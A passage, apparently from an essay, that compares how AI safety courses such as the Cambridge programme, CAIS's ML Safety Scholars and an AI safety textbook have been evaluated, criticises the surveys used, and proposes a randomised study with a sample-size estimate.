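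The organisers' surveys don't allow a fair comparison either. After the 2021 Cambridge programme, 42% of respondents were more concerned about AI risk and 5% were less concerned. Of the ML Safety Scholars graduates, 70% had come to think AI safety was more important. But only 83 of the 168 Cambridge participants responded, whereas CAIS required every graduate to answer, and the questions were different.

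These surveys measured opinions more than knowledge, so there are only hints about what people understood. Cambridge participants often said they were still confused about inner and outer alignment, the distinction at the centre of their course. zeshen finished CAIS's lectures unsure how alignment differed from robustness.

The Atlas's funding application on Manifund reported a poll in which 90% of participants in ML4Good, a series of AI safety bootcamps, preferred the book's draft to BlueDot's materials. The poll came from people seeking money for the book, and students may prefer a text even if it teaches them less.

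A better study would randomly assign willing applicants to one course or the other. Afterwards, researchers could give everyone the same unfamiliar incident, perhaps one from METR's catalogue, and ask what caused it and how to prevent another. Graders who did not know which course each person had taken would score the technical and organisational parts separately. If 50% of one group and 65% of the other gave a good answer, researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. CAIS enrolled 240 people in its first textbook cohort alone, so two organisations working together could recruit enough. Researchers could contact the participants again two years later to find out who was working on AI safety, and on which problems.
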